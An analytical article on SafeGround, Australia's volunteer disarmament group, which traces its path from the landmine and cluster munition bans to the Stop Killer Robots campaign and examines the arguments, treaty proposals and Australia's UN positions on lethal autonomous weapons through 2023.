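# SafeGround and the Australian campaign against killer robots

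## From landmines to cluster munitions, early 1990s to 2018

SafeGround Inc. is a small, volunteer-run disarmament organisation in Australia that grew out of the Australian campaign against landmines. It describes its work as reducing the harm from "legacy and emerging weapons". Legacy weapons, such as landmines and cluster munitions, keep killing people after a war has ended. The emerging weapons include lethal autonomous weapons. Since 2019, SafeGround has coordinated the Australian part of Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition.

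Once activated, an autonomous weapon system uses sensor data to select targets and apply force. Its user may choose an area, a period and a type of target, but its sensors and software determine the exact target, time and place. A remotely piloted drone is different because a pilot watches a video feed and chooses what to hit.

Meaningful human control is the degree of human judgment that the campaign says law and ethics require over a use of force. The standard applies to how people use a weapon, so using a machine for ten minutes over open sea might meet it, while using the same machine for a week in a city might not. The campaign calls an autonomous weapon used without such control a "killer robot".

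Stop Killer Robots is a coalition of non-governmental organisations that seeks a treaty on autonomous weapons. Diplomats call such a treaty a legally binding instrument because it obliges the states that join it, unlike a voluntary declaration. SafeGround joined the coalition after more than two decades of work on the earlier bans on landmines and cluster munitions.

### The landmine network

The Australian campaign began in Adelaide. Sister Patricia Pak Poy, a Catholic nun of the Sisters of Mercy and a former school principal, had learned on the Thai border what landmines were doing to Cambodian refugees. In late 1991 she organised a petition about the mines. *A Petition of Lasting Significance* (Stranger 2016) reports that 1,400 people signed it and that a federal MP presented it to Parliament in February 1992. In 1993, according to SafeGround's *Our History*, a group of Australian non-governmental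 organisations raised funds for a national coordinator, and Pak Poy took the job.

SafeGround gives inconsistent dates for its own start. Its home page gives 1992, its history dates the coordinator's post from 1993, and its *Who We Are* gives "the early 1990s". Pak Poy's honours citation dates the network's inception to 1993, as quoted in *A much admired campaigner for peace and a Sister of Mercy*, an obituary in The Southern Cross, a Catholic newspaper. The 1992 date may come from the Adelaide petition or from the launch of the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, which Williams (1999), in *The International Campaign to Ban Landmines*, dates to October 1992. The Australian network became that campaign's national branch.

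The network demanded a total ban on producing, stockpiling, transferring and using anti-personnel mines. In 1995 it made this demand in a second, nationwide petition. SafeGround says the petition had 219,000 signatures when it was presented to government representatives and gained 25,000 more by the end of the year. The Joint Standing Committee on Treaties' *Protocols II and IV to the Inhumane Weapons Convention* (1996), the transcript of a parliamentary hearing that December, records other totals. Pak Poy told the committee 243,000 and a Caritas representative said 240,000, both close to SafeGround's total of 244,000. The head of the Australian Council for Overseas Aid said over 300,000, which is hard to reconcile with the other figures.

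Government policy changed soon afterwards. Pak Poy told the committee that Australia had once defended mines as legitimate and too useful to give up, but had come to support a global ban. Australia also suspended its own operational use of mines from 15 April 1996, according to *Cluster Munition Ban Policy*, a country record by The Monitor, the research arm of the international campaigns. But the government reserved the right to use mines again in extreme circumstances, and Pak Poy called the result a compromise that left Australia open to charges of hypocrisy.

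SafeGround says the network was instrumental in this change. That seems plausible, though its influence is hard to separate from other factors. A new government had just taken office, aid agencies and the Red Cross were lobbying for the same change, and by May 1996 more than 40 states supported a total ban.

### Why both treaties came from outside the CCW

The obvious place to negotiate a ban was the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 UN treaty with separate protocols for different kinds of weapon. Its parties decide by consensus, so a text goes forward only if no party objects. This rule keeps the major military powers in the negotiations, and they accept any agreed result as their own, but any one of them can block or weaken a proposal.

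John Borrie's *Unacceptable Harm* (2009), a history published by the UN's disarmament research institute, describes how the rule worked in the case of landmines. A review conference met in several sessions in 1995 and 1996 and produced an amended protocol instead of a ban. States could keep using anti-personnel mines that met certain technical standards, and could put off meeting some of those standards for nine years. Pak Poy went through the wording for the parliamentary committee. The protocol defined a mine as a device "primarily" designed to explode near a person, which left room for devices with another stated purpose, and several protections applied only "if feasible". She still wanted Australia to ratify, arguing that a weak binding rule was better than none.

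In October 1996 Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, challenged governments to negotiate a ban within a year, outside the CCW and the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, which both work by consensus. Delegations from 85 states met in Oslo in September 1997. The United States asked for exceptions, including one for its minefields in Korea, and could have blocked the text if the conference had required consensus. It found little support and withdrew its proposals, and the conference adopted the Mine Ban Treaty on 18 September.

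Australia signed the landmines treaty in December 1997, with Pak Poy standing beside the foreign minister, Alexander Downer. *Still no action on landmines treaty* (Davis, 1998) reported her complaint that Australia had neither ratified the treaty nor begun destroying its stockpile, and her worry that Washington was pressing its allies to move slowly. Australia ratified the treaty in January 1999 and, according to The Monitor, destroyed 128,161 mines that year.

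The 1997 Nobel Peace Prize went jointly to the International Campaign to Ban Landmines and its coordinator, Jody Williams. SafeGround calls itself a co-recipient as a member of the campaign. This is fair in a limited sense, but its share was small, since the campaign had over 1,000 affiliated organisations according to the Nobel Committee's announcement, reproduced in the Canadian Museum for Human Rights' *Jody Williams and the campaign to ban landmines*.

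Cluster munitions followed the same path a decade later. The CCW's review conference of November 2006 did not agree to negotiate a ban, and Norway invited willing governments to separate talks, which became known as the Oslo process. Borrie notes that the main ingredients of the landmine effort came back in some form: field evidence of harm, a strong civil society campaign, a core group of small and medium-sized states, and a humanitarian aim in place of an arms-control one. The main weakness of the landmine effort also came back. China, India, Israel, Pakistan and Russia had stayed away from the landmine negotiations, and the United States, Russia, Israel and Pakistan stayed outside the cluster munitions treaty.

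### Lebanon, the Ban Bus and Dublin

Between the two treaties, government money paid for some of the network's work. The South East Asia Program, a joint venture with the Australian aid agency AusAID, encouraged governments in the region to join the Mine Ban Treaty. It also funded a book of photographs from Laos by John Rodsted, a photographer and member of the network. In April 2004 the government supported a regional workshop in Kunming, which SafeGround describes as the first of its kind in China. The program's second phase followed in 2005.

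A cluster munition is a bomb, shell or rocket that opens to scatter smaller explosives, called submunitions, over a wide area, often by the hundreds. Many fail to explode on landing and then lie in the ground much as mines do. Rodsted went to Lebanon straight after the 2006 war between Israel and Hezbollah to document the results. SafeGround's history refers to four million cluster bombs dropped on urban areas, but that figure makes sense only as a count of submunitions, which the network later estimated at 2.5 to 4.5 million. SafeGround also says that his photographs and reports helped Norway advance the case for a ban. No independent account confirms this, though Borrie thanks Rodsted and his colleague Mette Eliseussen for helping with Borrie's own history.

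In 2008 Rodsted and Eliseussen drove a "Ban Bus" around Europe to promote the treaty, as they had done in North America for the landmine ban. According to SafeGround's history, the trip ended in Geneva in time for the signing, but according to Eliseussen (2016), in *Sixth anniversary of the Convention on Cluster Munitions*, it ended in Oslo. Her version is more likely, because governments signed the treaty in Oslo on 3 and 4 December 2008.

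The network also had more direct access to the negotiations, because Australia included its representatives in official delegations. When 110 governments finished the text in Dublin in May 2008, the network's coordinator, Mark Zirnsak, commended the government but listed three loopholes that he said the Department of Defence had wanted and got. Australia could assist American forces that used cluster munitions, keep its newly bought SMArt 155 artillery shells, and retain cluster munitions for training with no fixed limit. The last loophole turned out to matter little, since Australia destroyed its live training stock in 2013.

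### The 2009 submission and the 2012 Act

Parliament's Joint Standing Committee on Treaties examines treaties before Australia ratifies them. In April 2009 the Australian Network to Ban Landmines and a synod of the Uniting Church in Australia sent the committee their joint *Submission on Convention on Cluster Munitions* (2009). They asked that Australia ratify the convention as early as possible and make everything it prohibited a criminal offence.

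Most of the submission argued against cluster munitions on four grounds: the wide area they cover, their inaccuracy, the duds they leave behind, and children's attraction to small, bright objects. One American rocket launcher could fire twelve rockets carrying 7,728 submunitions. At the 84 per cent reliability that the US Department of Defense had reported, a single volley would leave about 1,236 live submunitions on the ground. Better engineering had not solved this problem. The Israeli M85 submunition had a self-destruct mechanism and a claimed failure rate of 2 per cent, but a clearance adviser in Lebanon put the real figure at about 15 per cent. On accuracy, the submission cited Ishaq Suleiman, an Afghan village hit by five cluster bombs meant for a Taliban headquarters 1.7 kilometres away.

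The submission expressed regret that Australia's allies had used cluster munitions in Iraq and Afghanistan. It did not object to Article 21, the convention's clause on joint operations, which Zirnsak had criticised the year before. Perhaps the network put speed first, since the convention had only six of the 30 ratifications it needed to take effect. Other witnesses raised the clause, and the committee took it seriously. The Joint Standing Committee on Treaties' *Convention on Cluster Munitions* (2009) recommended ratification, and asked the government to guard against inadvertent assistance with cluster munition attacks and against Australian investment in manufacturing the weapons.

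The government's 2010 bill made the dispute public. In *Cluster bombs*, Lorel Thomas, the network's coordinator, objected that the bill let Australians help an ally use cluster munitions, let foreign forces store them in Australia, and did not cover indirect investment. Eureka Street's *Coming clean on cluster munitions* reported that Malcolm Fraser, a former prime minister, and Paul Barratt, a former head of the Defence Department, backed the network. A Senate committee recommended no changes. The Senate passed the bill by 29 votes to 10 in August 2012, according to the Aotearoa New Zealand Cluster Munition Coalition's *Australia adopts new law banning cluster bombs* (2012).

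The Parliament of Australia's *Criminal Code Amendment (Cluster Munitions Prohibition) Act 2012* (2012) did give the network what it had asked for in 2009. Anyone who uses, makes, acquires, stockpiles or transfers a cluster munition faces up to ten years in prison, and so does anyone who intentionally helps another person to do so. The exceptions are where the trouble lies:

| Issue | What the Act provides | What critics said | The government's answer |
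|---|---|---|---|
| Joint operations | A defence for Australians working with forces outside the treaty, unless Australia itself uses, makes, stockpiles or transfers the weapon, or expressly requests its use when the choice is solely Australia's | Australians could plan strikes, supply intelligence or refuel aircraft | Article 21 permits this, and the alliance with the United States depends on it |
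| Foreign stockpiles | A defence for visiting forces that keep cluster munitions on bases, ships or aircraft in Australia | The treaty forbids such help | As a matter of policy, Australia will not approve any |
| Investment | No specific ban | Money will keep flowing to manufacturers | Funding a producer with intent to assist production is already a crime |

The disagreement over joint operations was about how to read Article 21. Everyone accepted that a party to the treaty may fight beside a state that is not. The government held that this covers helping with an operation in which the ally drops cluster munitions, while the critics held that the ban on assistance still applies. The critics seem to have had the stronger case. Thomas reported that Earl Turcotte, the Canadian negotiator who was the article's principal author, called the Australian reading a misinterpretation. New Zealand had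 also shown that a narrower law was workable. Senator Scott Ludlam pointed out in *Dissenting Report* that New Zealand's 2009 Act protects soldiers who merely take part in joint operations and creates no exception for assistance.

Eliseussen's later claim that the Act "allows" investment in manufacturers is too broad, because intentional assistance is an offence. But intent is hard to prove, and an Australian investors' council told the Senate inquiry that the wording would have no practical effect on financing.

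### A new name

The network became SafeGround Inc. in 2013. Von der Borch (2017), in *A Path is Made by Walking it*, attributes the change to the network's widening interests. It had already added cluster munitions to its name, and had since taken up nuclear weapons and unexploded Second World War bombs in the Pacific. By 2015 it was surveying the continuing effects of those bombs, starting in Solomon Islands. The new name didn't refer to any particular weapon, which left room for the move into autonomous weapons.

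### How far the comparison with autonomous weapons holds

The soldier who lays a landmine does not know who will set it off or when, and people have a similar concern about autonomous weapons. Borrie calls mines "victim-actuated" and says they cannot distinguish combatants from civilians. At the 1996 hearing, Ian Buckley, a doctor from the Medical Association for Prevention of War, argued that a weapon that can never distinguish a soldier from a child is indiscriminate by design, and that existing law already forbids it. The same argument applies to any autonomous weapon that cannot make that distinction.

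But that condition may not hold, because sensors and software can improve, while a pressure plate can never recognise a civilian. The cluster munitions treaty even favours such improvement, exempting munitions that have fewer than ten submunitions, each weighing more than four kilograms, built to detect and engage a single target, and fitted with electronic self-destruct and self-deactivation mechanisms. The SMArt 155 shell, which carries two submunitions that identify a target by themselves, is exempt. In its 2009 submission, the network described such weapons' "advanced sensors, autonomous guidance packages" and said it knew of no evidence that they had caused humanitarian problems. They come close to the definition of an autonomous weapon given above, and arguably meet it. The concern in 2009 was duds scattered over fields, and on that measure a few sensor-guided submunitions were an improvement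 on hundreds of unguided ones. The objection that a person should choose the target came later. The M85 is a more useful precedent for campaigners because it was far less reliable in the field than claimed.

The larger weakness is that the campaign against autonomous weapons had no victims to cite. By 1996 surgeons had published data on mine injuries, deminers had counted the duds, and amputees were speaking to diplomats. In Laos alone, unexploded ordnance had killed or injured some 11,000 people since the war there ended. The campaign sought to ban autonomous weapons before they caused similar harm, so it had to argue from predicted harm and from principle.

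The CCW offers a precedent for banning a weapon in advance, the protocol against blinding laser weapons that its parties agreed in 1995. A Red Cross witness told the 1996 hearing that this was the first ban to precede battlefield use since the 1868 ban on exploding bullets. The parties decide by consensus, and the witness said that one country, she believed India, had refused to let the protocol cover civil wars. Pak Poy supported ratification but disliked the definition, which covered only lasers "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness. A ban on autonomous weapons is harder still to draft, because autonomy is a way of operating many kinds of weapon, including some that armed forces already own.

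## The Australian campaign and its case, from 2019

### The researchers' letters

More than a year before SafeGround joined the coalition, computer scientists asked the Australian government to support a ban. On 2 November 2017, 122 people who worked on AI and robotics in Australia wrote to the prime minister, Malcolm Turnbull. Toby Walsh, a professor of AI at the University of New South Wales (UNSW), organised the letter. Most signatories were university staff, and several worked for Data61, a government-backed research body.

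The letter, which UNSW published as *An International Ban on the Weaponization of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2017), said that weapons without meaningful human control over targeting "sit on the wrong side of a clear moral line". It asked Australia to announce its support for a ban at that month's CCW meeting in Geneva, and to work with other states on a new international agreement. Australia would have been the 20th state to call for a ban. The first 19, which Walsh listed in The Conversation, included Cuba, Egypt, Pakistan and the Holy See but no member of NATO, so Turnbull would have had to take a different position from Australia's closest allies. UNSW (2017) reported that Canadian researchers released a parallel letter to their prime minister at the same time. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two founders of deep learning, signed it.

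Walsh had already helped organise two international letters. More than 2,700 AI and robotics researchers signed the first within three weeks of its release in July 2015, according to Walsh's *We should not dismiss the dangers of 'killer robots' so quickly* (2015). He wrote that article in reply to the philosopher Jai Galliott, who wanted governments to welcome such weapons. The second was a warning that 137 founders of AI and robotics companies sent to the UN in August 2017. The signatories of a 2018 pledge, which Walsh also co-organised, went further by promising to take no part in developing, making, trading or using lethal autonomous weapons. Open Forum's *Tech leaders sign global pledge against autonomous weapons* counted 150 companies and more than 2,400 individuals among them.

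Julie Bishop, the foreign minister, answered the Australian letter on 1 March 2018. She called a ban premature, committed Australia to legal reviews of new weapons, and said there would always be "human interaction" with autonomous weapons, according to UNSW's *Open Letter to PM of Australia*. A person switching on a weapon would be enough to satisfy that last promise. Amnesty International later wrote to Bishop's successor, Marise Payne, asking Australia to support a treaty, as it reported in *Amnesty Calls on Australia to Support a Ban on Killer Robots*.

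### SafeGround takes over

SafeGround had no part in the 2017 letter. It joined Stop Killer Robots in January 2019, which Byrne (2019) announced on the 28th in *SafeGround joins Campaign to Stop Killer Robots*, and it took the lead in Australia at the same time. Australian groups had voiced concern for years, but *Australia Out of the Loop* (Caldwell, 2020) dates a coordinated campaign only from 2019.

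The Australian campaign is a small group of existing organisations. SafeGround's *Australia and Autonomous Weapons* (2025), a primer that ends with a pledge for parliamentarians to sign, lists the members as Digital Rights Watch, the Independent and Peaceful Australia Network, the Medical Association for Prevention of War, Pax Christi Australia, two Quaker bodies and SafeGround itself. Most are peace or church groups. The medical association argued against landmines in 1996. The international coalition grew over the same period from about 160 organisations to more than 240.

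The campaign had few resources. SafeGround runs on volunteers, and its campaign page, *Fully autonomous weapons*, listed a personal email address as the contact for organisations that wanted to join. The international coalition helped to pay for the 2020 report, which does not give the amount. Veterans of the earlier campaigns also helped. Mette Eliseussen of the Ban Bus designed the report, and John Rodsted, who had photographed the cluster munitions in Lebanon, hosted the podcast.

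SafeGround appointed Matilda Byrne as campaign coordinator at the start of 2019. She is usually called the national coordinator of the Australia Stop Killer Robots campaign, which is a different post from national coordinator of SafeGround, first held by Pak Poy. Byrne sits on SafeGround's national committee as head of the campaign. She had joined the committee as a student in 2015 and later served as secretary, according to SafeGround's *Matilda Byrne*.

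Byrne has also been a sessional lecturer at RMIT University in Melbourne, where she taught international relations, security, global governance and disarmament, according to a biography. Her doctoral research there was on humanitarian intervention rather than autonomous weapons, and she was still completing it in May 2025, when she appeared in an episode of SafeGround's *Stay In Command*. By February 2026 she was also co-president of the Australian Peace and Security Forum. The 2020 report, which she edited, calls RMIT "particularly problematic" for its defence research.

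### Dignity and the casualty argument

SafeGround launched *Australia Out of the Loop* in August 2020, and it remains the campaign's fullest statement of its case. Caldwell starts with human dignity, arguing that a machine cannot appreciate the value of a life, so letting it decide to kill someone is an affront to that person. She adds that this would be true even if engineers could program a weapon to make ethical judgments. Byrne also put this argument first in SafeGround's *Matilda Byrne on Australia's position on Killer Robots*, a podcast interview from September 2020.

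One difficulty is that war already kills people whom nobody has individually considered. A gunner who shells a map reference makes no judgment about each person there. Somebody also decides to launch an autonomous weapon, so its defenders can say that a human still decides, but earlier. If the machine makes fewer mistakes, civilians may have more reason to care about surviving than about who or what picked the target.

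In answer to questions from Josh Wilson, a member of parliament, the Department of Defence said in August 2021 that autonomous weapons could "save lives by minimising casualties and collateral damage" and reduce the risk to its own personnel. McNabb (2021), in *Australia's Position on Autonomous Weapons Inadequate; Time for Clearer Policy*, replied for SafeGround that unlimited use of these weapons would make escalation and political instability more likely.

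This doesn't really answer Defence's point, which was about the harm in a given attack, while McNabb's was about how many conflicts there would be and how far they would spread. Both could be right, and neither side offered figures. If, for example, a weapon halved civilian deaths per attack but led to three times as many attacks, it would kill 50% more civilians overall.

The dignity argument doesn't depend on those figures, which is its strength but also limits whom it persuades. People who judge weapons by how many people they kill will reject it if the machine proves more accurate, while those who think some ways of killing are wrong no matter how many lives they save will accept it.

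### The arguments from the laws of war

Caldwell then discusses international humanitarian law, the rules for conduct in armed conflict. Its rule of distinction requires armed forces to tell combatants from civilians. She argues that engineers can program a machine to recognise a gun and treat whoever carries it as a combatant, but a child in a war zone may pick up a gun from the ground. A soldier would see what was happening and hold fire, while the machine might shoot.

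The example rests on a prediction about technology. Caldwell had in mind a weapon that matches symbols against a list, and said that no one could program it with the necessary knowledge of context. Machine-learning systems learn from examples instead, and an AI model in 2026 can usually tell that a photograph shows a child holding a gun. It is less clear whether a cheap munition could do so through smoke, in a fraction of a second, against an enemy trying to fool it. The M85 submunition failed far more often in Lebanon than its makers had claimed, which is a good reason to distrust manufacturers' assurances. But this is an argument for demanding proof of performance, and it would no longer apply if manufacturers provided that proof.

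Byrne's second example in the podcast was a proposal by Australian researchers to teach a weapon never to fire on a red cross. She pointed out that an armed group could paint one on a van. She was right, but a painted red cross can also fool soldiers.

Proportionality requires a commander to weigh the military value of an attack against the expected harm to civilians. Caldwell calls this an inherently human judgment that nobody can quantify or program in advance. The Australian Human Rights Commission later made a stronger claim in evidence to a parliamentary inquiry. It called compliance "arguably impossible" for AI, however the technology develops, because AI cannot understand the intrinsic value of human life. This evidence appears in the inquiry chapter *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons related issues* (Parliament of Australia).

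There is a good reply to both. The military manual that Caldwell quotes assigns the proportionality judgment to "a commander", not to the weapon. A commander can make that judgment before launch, for a known area and a short period, as commanders do for a missile with a long flight time. The judgment becomes outdated as the weapon keeps operating, because civilians move and the target's military value changes. So proportionality strongly supports limits on area and duration, but supports a complete ban rather weakly.

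Caldwell offers the least argument on the rule of precaution. The manual requires "all reasonable precautions" to spare civilians, and Caldwell asserts that meaningful human control is the only way to take enough precautions when the targets are human. But if an autonomous weapon proved more precise than the alternatives, the rule would count in favour of using it.

Caldwell's last argument of this kind uses the Martens Clause, under which people remain protected by established custom, "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience" where no treaty applies. She dates the clause to 1977, but it first appeared in the Hague Convention of 1899. She argues that a weapon without human control violates the principle of humanity, and that the AI researchers' open letters show what the public conscience is. The letters are not enough to support the second claim, since 122 specialists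 do not represent the public. SafeGround's 2025 primer instead cites a survey in which Australian military cadets were less willing to deploy with autonomous systems as human control decreased.

The legal case as a whole also contains a tension, because if these weapons already break the law, as Caldwell argues, it is not obvious why states need a treaty. She answers that a treaty would strengthen and clarify the rules. Rain Liivoja, a law professor at the University of Queensland, took the opposing view. He told the inquiry in March 2024 that existing rules can in principle deal with any new technology, although many may need fresh interpretation. The inquiry's subcommittee agreed with him. But his qualification about interpretation is a large concession, because each state would interpret the rules for itself.

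### Accountability and the threshold for war

The accountability gap is the concern that nobody would be guilty of a crime if an autonomous weapon killed a group of civilians by mistake. Criminal law generally requires a guilty mind as well as a criminal act, and a machine has no mind in the relevant sense. A commander is liable for a subordinate's crime only if he knew or should have known of it. Caldwell argues that nobody can foresee the errors of a system whose workings are opaque, so no human would be guilty either. The Human Rights Commission listed programmers, manufacturers, commanders, the soldiers who deploy the weapon and political leaders as candidates for blame, and feared a "responsibility vacuum".

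Liivoja accepted that there might be no individual with the necessary intent, but he answered that the state which chose to use the system would still be responsible. The subcommittee adopted this view too. So the two sides agree that there is a gap in criminal law but disagree about how much it matters. State responsibility can lead to compensation, but it sends nobody to prison, and victims have little power to invoke it against a strong state. But the gap isn't peculiar to autonomous weapons. When an ordinary missile malfunctions and hits a house, often nobody has committed a crime either. The argument seems strongest when a commander uses a weapon knowing that he cannot predict what it will do, and the law could treat that decision as reckless.

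Caldwell's final major argument is that the need to send troops deters governments from fighting. A state that could fight without risking its soldiers would do so more often, she says, and civilians would suffer. This is plausible, but it applies equally to cruise missiles and remotely piloted drones, and she gives no evidence from either. Governments also owe their own soldiers protection, and few people would want an army to take more casualties to make its government more cautious about going to war.

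In SafeGround's *Mary Wareham on the Killer Robot Campaign* (2020), Mary Wareham, the New Zealander who then coordinated the international campaign, described a more specific worry, that autonomous weapons could escalate a conflict. Two opposing systems, each built in secret, could meet and react to each other faster than people can intervene, much as trading algorithms have set off stock market crashes.

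Some opponents of a ban accept much of this but think a treaty would fail. In 2017 a Dr Davis told SBS, the Australian broadcaster, that there was no effective way to verify what a country was doing with the technology, and that Australia had to keep its advantage because its adversaries would build such weapons anyway. Verification is difficult because a software update could turn a supervised weapon into an unsupervised one. Campaigners rely on stigma instead. Caldwell argues that manufacturers avoid unlawful weapons, and Walsh draws a comparison with chemical weapons, which states banned although the underlying chemistry has peaceful uses. Stigma worked on many governments in the landmine and cluster munition campaigns, but not on several of the major military powers.

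In a statement looking ahead to the 2019 talks, *CCW Meeting of High Contracting Parties*, the Australian Permanent Mission to the UN in Geneva said that "uncontrolled or unpredictable systems have no military utility". If so, nobody would want the weapons that the campaign fears. Wareham's answer to governments that disclaim any interest in such weapons was to ask why they then objected to a ban.

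### From a ban to a treaty design

In 2020 the campaign wanted a treaty to pre-emptively ban the development, production and use of fully autonomous weapons, which Caldwell defined as those able to select and engage targets without meaningful human control. Because such control depends on how a weapon is used, the ban could cover some uses of a machine but not others.

By December 2021 SafeGround had changed its request. McNabb called for a ban on two kinds of autonomous weapon and regulation of the rest. Byrne (2024), in *Taking Action to Stop Killer Robots*, likewise asked for "specific prohibitions". The 2025 primer sets out the design in full, on pages taken from the international coalition's guide for policy makers, so the credit for it belongs mainly to the coalition. It has three parts:

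- **A general duty.** States must keep meaningful human control over any use of force by a system that detects and engages targets with sensors.
- **Two prohibitions.** States may not use autonomous weapons that target people. Nor may they use systems that are incapable of meaningful human control, such as those whose location and running time nobody can limit, or whose triggers for firing nobody can predict or understand.
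- **Obligations for everything else.** Other autonomous weapons remain legal, subject to rules that secure human control in practice.

Wareham had explained in 2020 what such rules might contain. The operator should know the surroundings, understand how the system works and what it might identify as a target, and have time to think. The weapon should be reliable, send back relevant information, and let a person intervene after launch. The user should limit where it operates, for how long, and against what.

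Under this design, a gun that fires automatically at incoming missiles would stay legal if its crew supervised it properly, but a sentry gun that fires at human body heat would be banned however accurate it was. The SMArt 155 shell, which Australia fought to keep in 2008, targets armoured vehicles, so it would probably be subject to the obligations but not to either prohibition.

The newer design is better because it relies less on claims about what machines can never do. The ban on targeting people is based on dignity and holds even if sensors become perfect. The second ban is based on the problems of prediction and accountability, and the obligations cover cases where distinction and proportionality depend on circumstances. But a weapon that targets tanks also kills the crews inside, and it is not clear why this violates their dignity less than targeting them directly would. The campaign's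 best answer is probably the practical one that tank crews are rarely civilians and that a weapon not built to detect people is harder to use against a crowd.

Byrne's arguments have shifted with the demand. In 2020 she talked mostly about what killer robots would do if armies built them. Her 2023 article for the Australian Institute of International Affairs, *Australia is Lagging in its Approach to Autonomous Weapons*, focused on Australia's duty to accept legal rules in a field where it was innovating. Her 2024 University of Melbourne policy brief, *Autonomous Weapons Must Be Controlled Urgently*, urged the government to advocate for a binding instrument at that September's UN Summit of the Future.

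In *Red Lines & AI Warfare*, Byrne (2026) adds an argument aimed at defence officials. Australia, Britain and the United States are developing military AI together under the AUKUS security agreement, and she says common rules would spare them from working with three different readings of the law.

She could also cite current wars, which the campaign could not do at the start. Her main example is Israel's use in Gaza of Lavender and the Gospel, AI systems that generate lists of targets. These systems recommend targets but do not apply force themselves, so they fall outside the usual definition of an autonomous weapon, and it is unclear how far the treaty in the primer would restrain them. They are still relevant to the campaign's deeper concern about human control, because an officer who hurriedly approves a machine's list may exercise very little of it. The loitering munitions in Ukraine,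 which circle an area while their sensors search for targets, are closer to the weapons the treaty would cover. The 2025 primer cites reports that both sides use versions with autonomous functions.

### Podcast, students and events

The campaign's first public events were small and local. In 2019 it held a photo stunt in Melbourne, a panel at UNSW with Byrne, Walsh and the political philosopher Jessica Whyte, and a workshop at a peace conference in Darwin. Campaigners gathered outside Parliament House in Canberra in February 2020 and held a panel in Adelaide in March. The pandemic then moved most of the work online, including the launch of the report.

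The podcast, *Stay in Command*, began in September 2020 with Rodsted as host. The Wareham interview is dated 1 September, and Byrne's 37-minute episode followed on 24 September, according to the podcast's listing. The series was still running in May 2025, when a new host, Lilly McKenzie, interviewed Byrne and Michelle Fahy, who researches the arms industry.

SafeGround also tried to reach students, because many Australian universities do research for Defence. Its student page, *Universities, Autonomy and Defence*, explains the connection, suggests actions and includes a survey. Two days before the report launch in August 2020, the campaign held a live Instagram discussion about universities and youth activism. That is the last dated youth event on its campaign page, but Byrne was still referring students to the university material in December 2024.

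In September 2021 Byrne, Walsh and Natasha Karner, a doctoral candidate at RMIT, gave a webinar called "The Urgent Need for a Killer Robot Ban" at the Raising Peace festival. SafeGround's website has listed a local group, Stop Killer Robots Canberra, since at least late 2021, but has little information about what the group does. SafeGround's accounts of this work include no attendance, download or audience figures, and its student page has an invitation to answer the survey but not the number of replies.

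## Australia's position and votes at the United Nations, 2014 to 2026

### "Premature", 2014 to 2021

The campaign's main demand concerns foreign policy, so its success depends largely on what Australian diplomats say and how they vote at the UN. States began debating autonomous weapons under the CCW in 2013 and have held dedicated meetings since 2014. In 2017 they gave the work to a Group of Governmental Experts, a body of national delegations that meets in Geneva and decides by consensus. Boulanin writes in *Intergovernmental efforts to address the challenges posed by autonomous weapon systems* that the underlying question has always been whether these weapons call for new binding law, such as another protocol to the CCW.

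Australia took part in every meeting from 2014 to 2019, according to SBS's *Killer robots a 'grave threat to humanity'*. It was willing to discuss definitions, existing law and military usefulness. In March 2019 it told the other delegations that autonomous technology had "distinct benefits" for humanitarian outcomes and for avoiding civilian casualties. It would not support a ban, although 30 states did by 2020. Walsh complained to SBS that Australia had often led on arms control but was now dragging its heels.

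Bishop called a ban premature in March 2018. In August 2021, the Department of Defence told Josh Wilson, in answer to his questions, that a ban or any new legal framework was premature because "there is a lack of consensus and understanding of the technology". Limited understanding of the technology is a fair reason for caution, since negotiators who misjudge what a machine will do may ban the wrong thing. The lack of consensus is a weaker reason, because Australia's refusal was part of the disagreement.

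SafeGround published its reply on 2 December 2021, shortly before the CCW's Sixth Review Conference. McNabb asked the government to support a binding instrument there and to rule out certain systems in its own policy. He also criticised Australia's conduct at the Group's September session. He said the delegation made constructive suggestions about surface details but, like Russia, the United States and Britain, rejected attempts to spell out limits on autonomy. He quotes nothing from the session to support this, though it fits what Defence had told Wilson a month earlier.

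Another MP, Maria Vamvakinou, had raised the issue in parliament on 23 November. She said that increasingly autonomous weapons were spreading "amidst the absence of new international regulations", and asked Australia to support a binding international ban and to consider domestic rules centred on human control. The Review Conference did not agree to negotiate a treaty, and the Group continued to meet.

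Wilson and Vamvakinou, both Labor members, had questioned the policy while Labor was in opposition. Labor won office in May 2022, but the policy changed very little.

SafeGround also promotes an international pledge for members of national, state and regional parliaments. Signatories promise to "support our governments to negotiate new international law" that ensures meaningful human control. This wording suits a country whose government already wants to negotiate, but an Australian government backbencher who signed it would be promising to support negotiations that the government did not want.

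### "Not yet right": the vote of November 2023

Every UN member can discuss disarmament in the General Assembly's First Committee, which adopts resolutions by majority vote, so no single state can block one. In 2023 Austria led the drafting of the committee's first resolution on autonomous weapons. The resolution put the subject on the next year's agenda and asked the Secretary-General to report on the views of states and other interested parties (Stop Killer Robots, 2023). It did not start treaty negotiations.

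The First Committee adopted the draft on 1 November by 164 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions. Australia voted in favour, and Belarus, India, Mali, Niger and Russia voted against, according to the UN General Assembly's official record, *First Committee 28th meeting* (2023). South Korea's delegate thanked "Australia and the other sponsors" for the draft, almost certainly meaning Austria.

Australia's delegate then explained the vote. She welcomed the report as a possible stimulus to the Geneva talks, but said the CCW was the most appropriate forum and Australia did not support parallel processes that would harm it. She said the time was "not yet right" for negotiating a binding instrument. Human Rights Watch later quoted this as "not yet ripe" and added that Australia had been saying so for a decade.

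Her main reason was that states first had to clarify how existing humanitarian law applies to these weapons. Australia had already submitted draft articles on this to the Group in March 2023, together with Canada, Japan, Poland, South Korea, Britain and the United States. The articles set out how the existing rules apply and how states could put them into effect.

This argument has some merit, because states that disagree about what proportionality requires of a commander who launches an autonomous weapon will struggle to write a treaty obligation about it. It is less clear that clarification has to come before negotiation. States usually discover where they disagree about a rule by trying to agree on its wording, and treaty negotiators could have used the draft articles as one of their starting points.

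The US delegate gave a very similar explanation of vote, also saying that the time was not right, that the seven-state draft was the best way to make progress, that work on existing law had to come first, and that the United States opposed a parallel process. Japan and South Korea likewise defended the Group as the proper forum. This suggests that Australia had coordinated its position with its allies. If so, an Australian campaign would find it hard to change that position by lobbying in Canberra alone.

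Australia wanted to keep the work in the CCW and to put off a treaty, but the first position did not require the second. Argentina and Pakistan also wanted the work to stay in the CCW, and they wanted it to produce a binding protocol there.

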